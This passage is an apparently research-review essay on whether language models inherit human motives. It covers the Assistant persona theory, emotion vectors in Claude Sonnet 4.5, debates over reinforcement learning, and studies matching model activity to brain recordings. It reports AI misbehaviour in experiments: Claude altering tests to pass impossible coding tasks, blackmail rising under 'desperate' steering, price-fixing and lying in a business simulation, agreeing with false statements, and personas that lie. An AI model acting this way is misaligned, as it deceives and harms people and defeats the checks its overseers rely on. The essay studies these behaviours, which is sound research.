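If the theory is right, the internal activity that represents the Assistant should resemble the activity that represents characters in ordinary text. Marks and colleagues describe work by Wang and colleagues, who found a pattern of internal activity in versions of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment and called it the "toxic persona" feature. The model behaved worse when they strengthened this feature and better when they suppressed it. The feature was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents.

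In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu and colleagues mapped model activity for hundreds of character types and found that the main direction of variation corresponded to how close a character was to the usual Assistant. Marks and colleagues report that this direction already exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional humans.

Two other studies traced personas and emotions back to pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for personality traits taken from early in pretraining still changed the same traits when added to the finished model's activity. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that researchers could detect emotional content in pretrained models as accurately as in models with further training.

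However, Marks and colleagues warn that patterns inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than patterns that post-training creates. If so, interpretability researchers may be finding mostly the inherited patterns, which would make the theory look better supported than it is.

A persona in the pretraining text also has little effect until post-training brings it out. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) added text about a desired persona from the start of pretraining. By the end of pretraining, this model scored 52.1% on a test of the intended values, against 49.3% for an ordinary model, a gap that could easily be chance. Most of the difference appeared only after post-training. Pretraining text seems to determine which characters a model can take on, and later training strongly influences which one appears.

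### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Emotions are a useful test case because they change what people do and people often describe them. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for emotions inside Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They began with 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each one, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, with a character who felt that emotion. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity for these 1,200 stories. They ignored the first 49 tokens of each, since the emotion might not be apparent yet, and averaged the rest. They then calculated:

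emotion vector = average for that emotion's stories − average across all the emotions

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common regardless of emotion. As a further precaution, the researchers found the main ways activity varies in emotionally neutral text, enough to account for half of its variance, and removed those from the vectors.

The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a cheerful user reported taking Tylenol and feeling great, and the researchers changed only the dose. At 8,000 milligrams, a life-threatening amount, the "terrified" vector was more active in the model's later layers than at 1,000. The user expressed no fear, so the increase must have reflected the danger of the dose.

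To see whether the vectors affect preferences, the researchers asked the model to choose between activities in all 4,032 ordered pairs from a set of 64. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (r = 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low (r = −0.74).

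A correlation could arise without the vectors influencing the choice, so the researchers added a vector to the model's internal activations while it processed the descriptions of half the activities, a technique called steering. They left the other half alone. Steering with "blissful" raised the Elo scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been winning half its comparisons against an equal rival would now win about 77% of them with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". The researchers repeated this with 35 vectors. The more strongly a vector had correlated with preference in the first experiment, the more it shifted preferences when they added it (r = 0.85).

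This is strong evidence that the vectors influence which option the model picks. It is weaker evidence about motivation, because the model only chose between descriptions of activities and never had to do them. The steering might also have worked by changing how the activities appeared to the model. For example, adding "hostile" to formatting tables may have made it seem like a nastier job.

The experiments on cheating and blackmail bear more directly on motivation. In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, the neuroscientist Nicole Rust explains that Claude sometimes responds to an impossible programming task by altering the tests meant to check its code. The "desperate" vector is more active in such cases, and adding it made Claude cheat in situations where it normally doesn't.

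Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, report that in a simulated company, strengthening "desperate" while suppressing "calm" raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%, and steering the other way reduced it to zero. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) repeats the figures but attributes the rise to "desperate" alone and the fall to "calm". According to Rust, the blackmail occurred in an early, unreleased version of Claude. Strengthening pleasant emotions ("happy", "loving" and "calm") also made Claude more likely to agree with false statements.

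### A feeling that lasts one token

Sofroniew and colleagues did not find an emotional state that persists in Claude's activity as a mood does in a person. The emotion vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant to the words being processed. They mostly reflect the user's feelings while Claude processes the user's message, then switch to the tone of the coming reply just before it begins. Their levels at those two points were almost unrelated (r = 0.11). Claude can still be consistently worried throughout a conversation, because attention lets it use earlier text to work out each time that worry is appropriate. By contrast, a person's heart keeps pounding for a while after a fright, even if they have stopped thinking about the cause.

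The psychologists Amit Goldenberg and James Gross think Claude's emotion vectors do less than emotions do. Fear narrows a person's attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for the whole episode. They argue that emotion vectors don't reorganise Claude's computation, which has a fixed structure, so they affect the output as any other feature of the context would. They also point out that brain imaging has not found a consistent signature for each human emotion. Claude's vectors are tidy by comparison, which suggests to them that the vectors represent knowledge about emotions rather than emotions themselves.

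Goldenberg and Gross are right about duration, but their claim about attention is less secure. Although a transformer's structure is fixed, its attention weights depend on the vectors being compared, so an active "afraid" vector could direct more of the model's attention to threats in the text. They give no measurement that rules this out. Researchers could test it by steering the model and recording the attention weights.

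An assistant's knowledge about desperation may be enough to predict its behaviour, whether or not it feels desperate. An assistant that blackmails because it represents its character as desperate is as dangerous to its victim as one that feels desperate. However, steering with emotion vectors can also have effects unlike anything in human psychology. In the study of small models, it made multilingual Qwen models switch to Chinese and a Gemma model produce emoji.

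### Is there anyone behind the character?

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant persona explains everything a chatbot does, or whether the model also has goals that belong to no character. They describe a range of views. At one extreme, the model is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask for its own purposes. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a program and has no goals.

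Their intermediate "router" view is not easily dismissed. If developers train a chatbot to keep users talking, the model might learn to switch personas whenever the user gets bored. Each persona could be sincere, and none would be trying to prolong the conversation, but the system as a whole would behave as though it had that goal.

The authors show that even deception could arise like this. In their example, a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows nothing after 2020. Developers train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to answer as a lying Alice or as Bob, who honestly doesn't know. Human psychology might help an investigator catch the lying Alice, who has something to hide, but it wouldn't help with Bob.

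The existing evidence counts against the extreme views. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue format, and it produced the technical contents of a notebook file, as a pretrained model might. A shoggoth with its own agenda would presumably have shown more sign of that agenda.

A different experiment is hard to reconcile with the operating system view. Researchers wrote a message in which a user flips a coin to decide Claude's task, with a pleasant probability problem for heads and a plan to poison a city's water for tails. They cut the message off just before the result and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the user's words. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, the pretrained model it was built from was usually near 50-50. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that the Assistant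 was not supposed to be writing. Those preferences may carry over to all the characters the model plays, or the model itself may have acquired them.

Some model behaviour doesn't look like anything a character would do. Models have answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and in a single reply Claude Haiku 4.5 called 3 + 5 = 8 incorrect and then correct. Strings of near-gibberish found by automated search can make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to the model playing the Assistant badly, as an ignorant or drunk author might write an implausible character.

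That may well be true, but if human-like behaviour confirms the theory and everything else counts as poor acting, no observation could count against it. Under a stricter version, bad acting would produce errors with no consistent purpose. Strange behaviour that reliably achieved something no plausible character would want would then be evidence of a goal outside the persona.

### The actress and her part

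Yudkowsky disputed the idea that imitation makes a system human-like in a 2023 post, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He argued that predicting people is different from being a person, and harder. A person asked for nonsense words can say anything, such as "morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". To achieve a low prediction error, a model has to predict "mongo" from the words before it. Similarly, anyone can multiply two primes and write down the product followed by the factors, but predicting the factors from the product is much harder.

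He compares the model to an actress who plays you, including your mistakes. She can correctly predict your errors without being as error-prone as you are. He concludes that, since the model's task differs from being human, it would be surprising if such systems thought as humans do.

Commenters objected that Yudkowsky had shown only that the training task is prediction, not what kind of system the training produces. His argument does show that human text sets no upper limit on a model's ability, and it is a good reason to doubt that models think like us internally. It is weaker evidence about their motives. An actress has reasons to depart from the script because she has a career and a private life, whereas pretraining reinforces only accurate prediction. A predictor that departed from its character to pursue other aims would predict worse. Even Byrnes, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath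 ASI*, rejects Yudkowsky's argument as applied to current models.

Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a related argument against calling AI "just" a next-token predictor. Brains can also be described as predicting their next sensory input, and nobody takes that as a full description of a person. This shows that a predictor can have motives, but it doesn't show which motives a particular predictor has.

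Soares reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked him why helpful chatbots shouldn't give us hope, Soares answered by comparing AI training to human evolution. That comparison fits current models poorly if Pope is right that training resembles learning within a lifetime.

### What reinforcement learning might wear away

The more serious threat to inherited motives comes from later training. Byrnes sorts a pretrained model's behaviour into three kinds: nice and staying nice, nice until betrayal becomes worthwhile, and grumpy or incoherent. Most kindness in human text is sincere, so the first kind greatly outnumbers the second. Training on human ratings removes much of the third kind, but it cannot separate the first two, because they look identical to the raters. If sincere cases outnumbered treacherous ones 19 to 1 before this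 training, the ratio would stay about the same.

Reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks is different because it rewards success however the model achieves it. Byrnes expects this to make treachery a larger share of the model's behavior, and he suggests that models gain competence but lose some of the niceness they inherited from human text. He has no measurements of that loss. His evidence is a general argument about reward, along with reports from heavy users that newer "reasoning" models lied and cheated more than earlier ones. He grants that some of the cheating came from faulty training tasks that developers can fix.

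Marks and colleagues also expect that greatly expanded post-training could create goals that belong to no persona. Networks that learn chess or Go from scratch by reinforcement learning have no human characters to draw on, yet they pursue wins very effectively. But Marks and colleagues had the impression that their theory predicted assistants' behaviour no worse after 2025, a year in which post-training grew substantially. They think deep learning tends to reuse what a network already has, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers. Experiments on how much post-training teaches from scratch have given mixed results. Language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, but small ones trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire new abilities.

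Individual cases of bad behaviour rarely show whether reinforcement learning has eroded the motives a model learned from human text. Told to maximise profit in a simulated business, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices with its competitors and lied in negotiations. Reinforcement learning might have eroded its scruples, or it might have been playing a ruthless businessman, a common character in human writing. Developers could learn more by saving copies of a model throughout reinforcement learning and testing each one in situations that the training never rewarded, such as a chance to help someone when doing so would hinder the task. If Byrnes is right, the model should act less kindly in these situations as training continues, even after developers have fixed the faulty tasks.

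*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* raises a problem that would remain even if the persona theory were true. Human text contains no real examples of a superintelligent AI, so a model trained to that level would have to extrapolate from the characters in its training data, and the result might not be what people would want. Marks and colleagues favour adding stories about admirable AIs to the training data, and cite Tice and colleagues, who found that such text in pretraining led to better-behaved assistants. These stories should help with traits that are rare in fiction, such as being comfortable with being switched off, but their writers would also have to guess how a good superintelligence would behave.

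### Psychology more than circuits

If models get their motives from text, the human findings most likely to apply to them are about how people act, what they say they feel and what they infer about one another's characters, because text records these things. Emergent misalignment resembles how people judge character, since we expect someone who secretly sabotages a customer's software to be untrustworthy elsewhere. A psychologist might also have predicted the results of the cheating experiments from studies of people under pressure.

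Findings about neural circuits have no such route into a model. Pretraining rewards predicting the right next word, regardless of how the model does it internally. Someone predicting Claude's internals from brain scans would have expected variable, scattered patterns for each emotion, but Sofroniew and colleagues found consistent ones. The hypothalamic cell groups that Byrnes describes may explain why people wrote so much about friendship, but a model can learn from that writing without any counterpart to those cells.

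Even psychological findings apply imperfectly to models, because models learn about people as writers portray them. If characters in novels usually calm down after shouting, a model will write an Assistant who does the same, even if experiments show that shouting makes real people angrier. A study of friendship can help predict whether an assistant will stay loyal to a user who can no longer do anything for it in return, provided that friends in written text behave like the friends in the study and that later training keeps selecting a loyal character.

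## What does it show when a model's activity predicts brain activity?

Researchers can predict part of a person's brain activity from a language model's internal activity when both process the same text, even though pretraining doesn't require a model to work like a brain inside. A model that resembles a brain inside might also contain a stand-in for M, which would weaken the disanalogy objection. But the resemblance is evidence about motivation only if researchers' methods could detect shared motives, and if they record the parts of the brain that produce them. The usual term for a close match, "brain alignment", is misleading because it doesn't refer to whether a system shares human values.

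### How to predict a brain from a network

An encoding model is a formula that converts a network's activity into a prediction of brain activity. Researchers build and test one in five steps:

1. People read or listen to a text while a scanner records their brains. Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which changes over several seconds as nearby neurons become more or less active, in small cubes of tissue called voxels. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) picks up magnetic fields outside the head. It is much faster but gives a blurrier picture of where the activity comes from.
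2. The researchers run a language model on the same text and save the activity of one layer, which is a list of numbers for each word.
3. Using most of the recordings, they find the weights that best convert the model's numbers into the activity of one voxel.
4. They use these weights to predict the voxel's activity in recordings they held back, and calculate the correlation between prediction and measurement. They repeat this for other voxels and layers, and often report the best layer.
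5. They divide the result by the noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score that any model could achieve with such noisy recordings.

The third step usually relies on ridge regression, which chooses the weights w that minimise:

‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

Here y is the voxel's recorded activity, and X holds the model's activity, with a row for each moment and a column for each unit. The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Without it, a regression on thousands of units could fit a few hundred scans almost perfectly by matching their noise.

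The noise ceiling exists because a brain never responds to the same sentence in exactly the same way twice, and scanners add noise. Researchers can estimate it from how well repeated scans agree, or from how well one person's brain activity predicts another's. Dividing a model's score by the ceiling makes scores easier to compare across regions and models, according to *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026). If a model's correlation with a voxel is 0.2 and the ceiling is 0.4, its corrected score is 0.5. But if both are 0.02, the corrected score is 1, even though the model predicts almost nothing in the recordings.

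### Comparing two tables of distances

Representational similarity analysis compares a brain with a network without fitting weights. Researchers show the same stimuli to a person and a network, and measure how much each system's activity differs between every pair of stimuli. This gives one table of distances for the brain and another for the network, and the score is the correlation between the two tables. If each system responds similarly to "dog" and "wolf" but very differently to "dog" and "spoon", the score will tend to be high despite the physical differences between the systems.

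A small example shows what this method can miss. Two systems, one kind and one cruel, each have two units and respond to three sentences about an adult and a child. The first unit tracks how much the system favours the event described, and the second responds to physical contact.

| | The adult comforts the child | The adult walks past | The adult hits the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind system | (3, 4) | (0, 0) | (−3, 4) |
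| Cruel system | (−3, 4) | (0, 0) | (3, 4) |

In the kind system, comforting and hitting are each at a distance of √(3² + 4²) = 5 from walking past, and at a distance of 6 from each other. The cruel system has the same three distances, so the correlation between the two tables is 1. The systems are identical by this measure, although one would comfort the child and the other would hit it.

An encoding model would not detect the difference either. A regression could predict the kind system's first unit perfectly by multiplying the cruel system's first unit by −1, and its predictions would stay perfect for new sentences as long as the systems kept disagreeing. So even if researchers recorded the cells that represent value, they could not tell from a perfect score whether the two systems wanted the same things.

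### Better models, closer matches

Much of the modern debate stems from a 2021 study by Martin Schrimpf and colleagues, which compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings. GPT2-XL, a large model for its time, scored highest, and in one dataset it accounted for 100% of the variance that the noise ceiling allowed. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) recounts that researchers took this as a sign that the brain, like GPT-2, may be optimised to predict the next word. Models with random weights also scored surprisingly well, which led some to speculate that the transformer design is somewhat brain-like.

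The largest comparison since then, *Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), covers 630 models, 36 of them language models and the rest vision models. It used fMRI recordings of four people looking at photographs. The vision models processed the same photographs, and the language models processed human-written captions of them. Models that did better on standard tests of ability also matched the brain more closely, with a correlation of 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models.

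These figures mean that ranking the models by ability gives roughly the same order as ranking them by brain match, which could happen even if every match were poor. The 0.89 is not a correlation between a language model's activity and a brain's. The conference version of *Alignment between Brains and AI* adds that the language result reflects the meaning of what people saw, because the people in the scanner were viewing images, not reading.

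Shen and colleagues also followed one family of language models through training. The match with the brain began to rise after about 1% of training and levelled off at around 10%, when scores on two language tests were about halfway to their maximum. They first suggested that brain-like activity might be a necessary step towards ability. In the conference version, they say more cautiously that such activity appears early and predicts later performance. The match may come early because a model learns roughly what words mean before it can use them to answer questions.

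In *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path as the human brain*, Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025) compared the order of processing in language models and the brain, using MEG recordings of three people who each listened to ten hours of audiobooks. For nine layers of each model, they found the moment after a word began at which the layer best matched the brain. Deeper layers matched later brain responses. On average across models, the correlation between a layer's depth and the time of its best match was 0.99.

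The effect grew with model size and context length. Among models that differed only in size, the correlation rose from 0.44 for the smallest, which was not statistically significant, to 0.96 for the largest. For one Llama model, it rose from 0.19 with no context to 0.93 with 1,000 words. Recurrent models such as Mamba showed the same order as transformers, but models with random weights did not. This fits the earlier conclusion that a network's parts matter less than what it learns.

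Processing information in the same order is still weak evidence that a model and a brain use the same steps. Any system that understands speech must register a word before combining it with the rest of the story, so two quite different systems could both move from simple to more complex information.

Evidence also suggests that the match extends beyond language. In *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025), people saw the same concept in sentences, pictures and clouds of related words. Language models best predicted activity in the brain areas that responded consistently to a concept in all three forms. This held even in an area involved in vision but not in language, which suggests that the models and the brain represent meaning in somewhat similar ways.

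### What simpler features can predict

High scores can come from features that have little to do with how a brain processes language. Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed the recordings from the 2021 study, focusing on a dataset in which people read short passages and the scanner took one image after each sentence.

Earlier studies had randomly assigned sentences to training and test sets. Brain activity drifts slowly, so images taken close together tend to look alike. If sentences 1 and 3 of a passage are used for training and sentence 2 for testing, a formula can predict the response to sentence 2 fairly well without any information about the words. To show this, the researchers built features that recorded only which sentences were close together in the same passage. With random assignment, these features predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did, and they accounted for 82% of GPT2-XL's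 score in one experiment and 63% in the other.

Feghhi and colleagues then split the data so that no passage appeared in both the training and test sets. GPT2-XL now explained only about 3% to 4% of the variance in the recordings, before any correction for noise. Three simple features (the length of a sentence, its position in the passage and a fixed list of numbers representing each word's meaning) accounted for 81% of GPT2-XL's score in one experiment and 90% in the other. For models with random weights, length and position alone accounted for essentially all of the score. This removes most of the reason to think that the transformer design is brain-like before training.

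These datasets were small, and Feghhi and colleagues note that complex features might matter more in studies with more data from each person. But a newer study with more people found something similar. In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used recordings of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. Their main model, BERT, a transformer that reads in both directions, predicted activity in many of the same brain regions in all three languages, so the effect is not specific to English. But FastText, which gives a word the same numbers wherever it appears, predicted brain activity at least as well.

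Context did help explain some brain activity. In 46 of 416 brain regions in the English recordings, BERT's deepest layer explained some activity that its context-free input could not. But regions known for processing context were not especially common among those 46.

Yang and colleagues found no steady progression from early layers to higher brain regions, which seems to conflict with Raugel's result, but differences in method may explain this. Yang's team took an fMRI scan every two seconds, which is too slow to follow individual words. They also gave the models only the current sentence, about 15 words on average, and Raugel and colleagues had found that short contexts weaken the effect. BERT may also have been a poor choice, because models that read in both directions showed much less of the ordering in Raugel's data. The two studies therefore agree more than they appear to, and both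 suggest that a match depends heavily on what researchers measure.

In a stricter test from vision research, *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models with the visual cortex of ten people who watched short videos. Many models with very different designs and training scored about equally well. In linear prediction, some models predicted a person's brain activity as well as another person's brain activity did, or better. This doesn't show that those models are more brain-like than a human brain, because noise in a person's recordings lowers the brain's score, and a network's activity has no such noise.

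Höfling and colleagues therefore looked at patterns across regions. Activity in one person's primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, matches activity in each visual area of another person's brain to a characteristic degree. These patterns were very similar across people. A model of the primary visual cortex should reproduce the whole pattern, including the weaker matches to areas that do other jobs. None of the models did this as well as another human brain. Models in the V-JEPA 2 family, which had the highest ordinary scores, reproduced the patterns poorly for most regions.

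Höfling and colleagues conclude that a network can be a good tool for predicting brain activity without being a good model of how the brain works. A clear example of such a tool is TRIBE v2, which d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) describe in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*. They built it from more than 1,000 hours of fMRI recordings of 720 people, and it can predict the responses of people who weren't in its training data. Its success is weak evidence about whether ordinary AI models become brain-like, because its developers trained it to predict brain activity.

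In *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, Jia (2026) required each match between a language model and brain activity to beat strict controls, reproduce patterns across the brain and depend on a specific feature of the model. None of the 146 combined results met all three requirements, although repeated recordings of real brains did pass the pattern test in one dataset. A useful but partial resemblance would fail because it wouldn't meet every requirement. The finding applies to the recordings and models that Jia analysed, and doesn't rule out a closer match elsewhere.

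The similarity that remains after these tests is mostly in how models and brains represent the meanings of words and scenes. It is substantial, and surprisingly much of it can come from training on text alone. But it is much less than the shared computation that many people inferred from the early scores.

### Emotional scenes and damaged models

Failed predictions can be as informative as successful ones. In *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) used GPT-2 XL to predict MEG recordings of people reading *Harry Potter*, and repeated some analyses with Llama-2. They then had another language model propose differences between the 100 worst-predicted sentences and 100 well-predicted ones. The badly predicted sentences tended to be emotionally intense, to describe conflict, or to show characters using body language and interacting with their surroundings.

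Zhou and colleagues grouped these differences into social and emotional understanding, and common sense about the physical world. Human judges broadly confirmed that the leading descriptions fitted the badly predicted sentences better. But the list also included complicated grammar, which fits neither group. Most of the leading descriptions were also not statistically significant when the team repeated the analysis with recordings of a person listening to stories. The models are old by the standards of 2026, so these gaps may have narrowed.

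Zhou and colleagues found that further training on social and physical knowledge brought models closer to the brain recordings, so at least part of the gap was missing knowledge, which a model can acquire from text. Some of the rest may reflect the models' lack of a steering subsystem. When two characters quarrel, a reader may become tense, and the scanner records the tension along with the reader's understanding of the quarrel. A model that understands the quarrel but does not react to it would then predict the recordings badly. Nobody measured the readers' reactions separately, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the remaining gap was emotion.

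Most of this evidence is correlational. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) instead changed how well a model matched the brain and observed how the model's abilities changed. They used small versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama, and brain recordings of people reading *Harry Potter* or personal stories.

The researchers trained an extra component to predict brain activity from the model's own activity. They reversed the training signal that passed from this component to the rest of the model, so the model learned to remove whatever information the component was using. Meanwhile, they continued training the model to predict text. For comparison, they put other models through the same procedure with the scans in the wrong order, so that removing information about the scans would not remove anything related to the text.

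The models that had lost their match with the brain predicted the text about as well as the comparison models, but did worse overall on more than 200 tests of grammar, meaning and reasoning. Training models to match the brain more closely improved their results. With GPT-2, however, the effect fell just short of statistical significance for *Harry Potter* and was inconsistent for the other stories.

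This shows that the information a model shares with the brain is useful for language, but not that models and brains process it in the same way. If much of the match comes from the meanings of words, as Feghhi and colleagues found, removing the match should damage a model's grasp of meaning even if the model works nothing like a brain. Merlin and Toneva mention the hope that brain-aligned models will be safer, but they tested competence, not what a model prefers or how it treats people.

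### Which brain regions do the studies cover?

If Byrnes is right, human motives depend on the hypothalamus and brainstem, and on the circuits that learn from them. Other parts of the brain weigh up options. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists five that matter for valuation. The ventral striatum helps predict rewards, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, tracks how valuable things and actions are. The others are the orbitofrontal cortex above the eyes, the amygdala and the insula. The brain-prediction studies cover this territory thinly:

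| Study | What people did | Where researchers looked for a match | Valuation or drive regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Looked at photographs | 180 regions of the cortex | Orbitofrontal cortex |
| Raugel and colleagues | Listened to audiobooks | MEG sensors around the head | None separately |
| Feghhi and colleagues | Read passages or listened to stories | Mainly language areas | None |
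| Yang and colleagues | Listened to *The Little Prince* | 400 cortical and 16 deeper regions | Amygdala and parts of the striatum, among others |
| Höfling and colleagues | Watched short videos | Visual cortex | None |
| Zhou and colleagues | Read or listened to stories | MEG sensors around the head | None separately |
| Merlin and Toneva | Read stories | Mainly language areas | None |

None of these studies reports a result for the hypothalamus. Shen and colleagues say that language models match "limbic" regions best, but in the scheme they use, the limbic network is a set of areas in the cortex. The ones they name are in the orbitofrontal and temporal cortex, and the temporal areas are at least as relevant to memory and meaning as to emotion.

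Another project, *VIBE* (2025), built a system to predict the brain activity of people watching films and television, and limbic areas were among those it predicted worst. The paper notes that fMRI signals from these areas are notoriously noisy. The two results aren't strictly contradictory, since the earlier study compared patterns of similarity and *VIBE* predicted activity over time, but they are a reason not to draw strong conclusions from the label "limbic".

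Yang and colleagues come closest to the relevant circuits, predicting activity in the amygdala and in two parts of the striatum, the caudate and putamen. The average correlation across all the deeper regions was at most 0.035 without noise correction, or about 0.1% of the variance. The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts* reports that TRIBE v2, a newer tool, also makes predictions for areas below the cortex. But its original evaluation covered responses to faces, places, bodies, written words and language, according to *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026).

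Better scans of the same regions wouldn't be enough, because the people in these studies made no choices. They looked, read or listened, and received no reward that depended on what they did. The amygdala and striatum respond to many things besides a person's preferences, including surprising or emotional moments in a story. A model could predict some of that activity just by detecting that a scene is sad.

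FastText is the clearest evidence that these scores don't measure motivation. It is essentially a table that assigns each word a fixed list of 300 numbers. It has no goals and can't put together a sentence, yet it predicted brain activity at least as well as BERT did. A chatbot's success at the same task is therefore no reason to think it has human motives.

### A shared map and different destinations

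Two systems can represent the world in the same way and still have different goals, like the two learners whose rewards for food and company were reversed. If researchers scanned a poacher and a gamekeeper while they listened to the same description of a forest, much of their brain activity would probably match, but the match would reveal little about which of them wanted to shoot the deer.

The methods make this worse by ignoring differences that would matter. The similarity measure that Shen and colleagues used gives the same result if one system's activity is a mirror image of the other's, so it would count the kind and cruel systems as a perfect match. This is sensible for the measure's purpose, since there is no reason to expect a network and a brain to use the same units in the same direction. But researchers studying preferences mainly want to know the direction.

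Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, distinguish between models that show how something could happen and models that show how it actually happens in people. A language model that learns grammar without innate rules shows that such learning is possible, whatever is going on inside it. To explain how children learn grammar, it would also need an internal organisation that corresponds to theirs, and Suzuki and Sugawara argue that current models don't have this. Similarly, an assistant that stays loyal to its user shows that loyal behaviour is possible without a hypothalamus. But findings about the causes of human loyalty can be used to predict when the assistant will stop being loyal only if its internal organisation corresponds to that of humans.

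Shared representations are still useful for alignment. If a model groups events much as people do, the word "harm" will refer to roughly the same events for both, so developers will find it easier to describe what they want the model to avoid. It may also be easier to find the model's concept of harm and check when it is active. But the cruel system can also identify exactly which sentence describes harm, so this ability doesn't show that a model will avoid causing it.

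### An experiment on preferences

To learn about motivation, researchers would have to record valuation regions while people made choices with real consequences. Participants might divide money between themselves and a friend, or give up part of a break to help someone. A language model would receive equivalent choices in words and, as far as possible, carry out what it chose. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* proposes recording all five valuation regions at once with fMRI, though its purpose is to train AI on the data. Researchers could add the hypothalamus, although it is small and hard to image.

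The analysis would first have to rule out simple explanations. It would use each scanning session entirely for training or entirely for testing, and the model would have to predict brain activity better than word meanings, sentence length and measures of how exciting each choice was. Changing which option is rewarded between sessions would also help. If the blue envelope sends money to the friend in one session and the red envelope does so in the next, a fixed list of numbers for "blue" cannot predict the change.

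The researchers would also need to keep the regression from hiding a disagreement about values. They could fit the encoding model on choices about food, then test it on choices about people without adjusting the weights. Suppose the kind and cruel systems both give cake a value of +2 and mud a value of −2. The food choices would set the weight between their first units at +1. With that weight, the encoding model would predict that the kind system gives comforting the child a value of −3, walking past 0 and hitting the child +3. The actual values are +3, 0 and −3, so the correlation between predicted and actual values is −1, which reveals the disagreement that both standard methods missed.

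Even a correct prediction would not show that the model uses the predictive activity to choose. Merlin and Toneva's method could help test whether it does. Researchers could train one copy of the model to lose whatever predicts activity in people's valuation regions, train another copy with the scans shuffled, and then give both copies the same new choices. If the first copy understood the choices as well as the second but no longer favoured helping the friend, that would be good evidence that something in the model does part of what valuation does in humans, and it would weaken premise 3 for that motive in that model. If the first copy only became worse at understanding the choices, the researchers would have found more of the shared map.

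A failure to predict activity in the valuation regions would be harder to interpret. The model might lack any counterpart to human valuation, or the recordings might be too noisy to reveal one. The researchers could distinguish these explanations only if activity in one person's valuation regions predicted activity in another's well when both faced the same choices, so they should check this before testing any model.

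## When a model reproduces a psychology experiment, does the same cause lie behind it?

Psychologists can study motives without scanning brains, by giving people choices and recording what they do. Researchers can give language models the same choices, and models often choose as people do. Whether this weakens the disanalogy objection depends on why the models choose that way. The behaviour might have the same cause in a model as in people, but the model might also have learned from human records what people do, or developed the same behaviour in some other way.

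### From GPT-3 to Centaur

In 2023, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave GPT-3, an early large language model, classic tasks from cognitive psychology. It did as well as people or better on many short written problems, but small changes in wording could make its answers much worse. It also showed no sign of directed exploration, the strategy of choosing an option in order to learn about it.

Two years later, their group trained a model called Centaur specifically to behave like the participants in experiments (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*). They started from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. They turned each participant's session into a text containing the instructions, what the person saw, and what the person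 did. Only the responses counted towards the training loss, so Centaur learned to predict people's choices, not the rest of the text.

The team trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. The score was the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the person's choice, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, ordinary Llama 0.58, and the task-specific models built by psychologists 0.56. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 56% and 57%, respectively, for the person's choice. Centaur beat the task-specific models in all but one experiment.

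Centaur also did well on experiments that were not in its training data, Psych-101. One replaced a story about spaceships with a story about magic carpets, another added a third slot machine to a gambling task, and a third used logic questions from a law school admission test, although Psych-101 contains no logical reasoning tasks. Centaur predicted people's behavior better than Llama did in all three. It has therefore learned something more general than the specific results it was trained on, though the magic carpet task has the same underlying structure as the spaceship task.

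### Predicting a choice and making one

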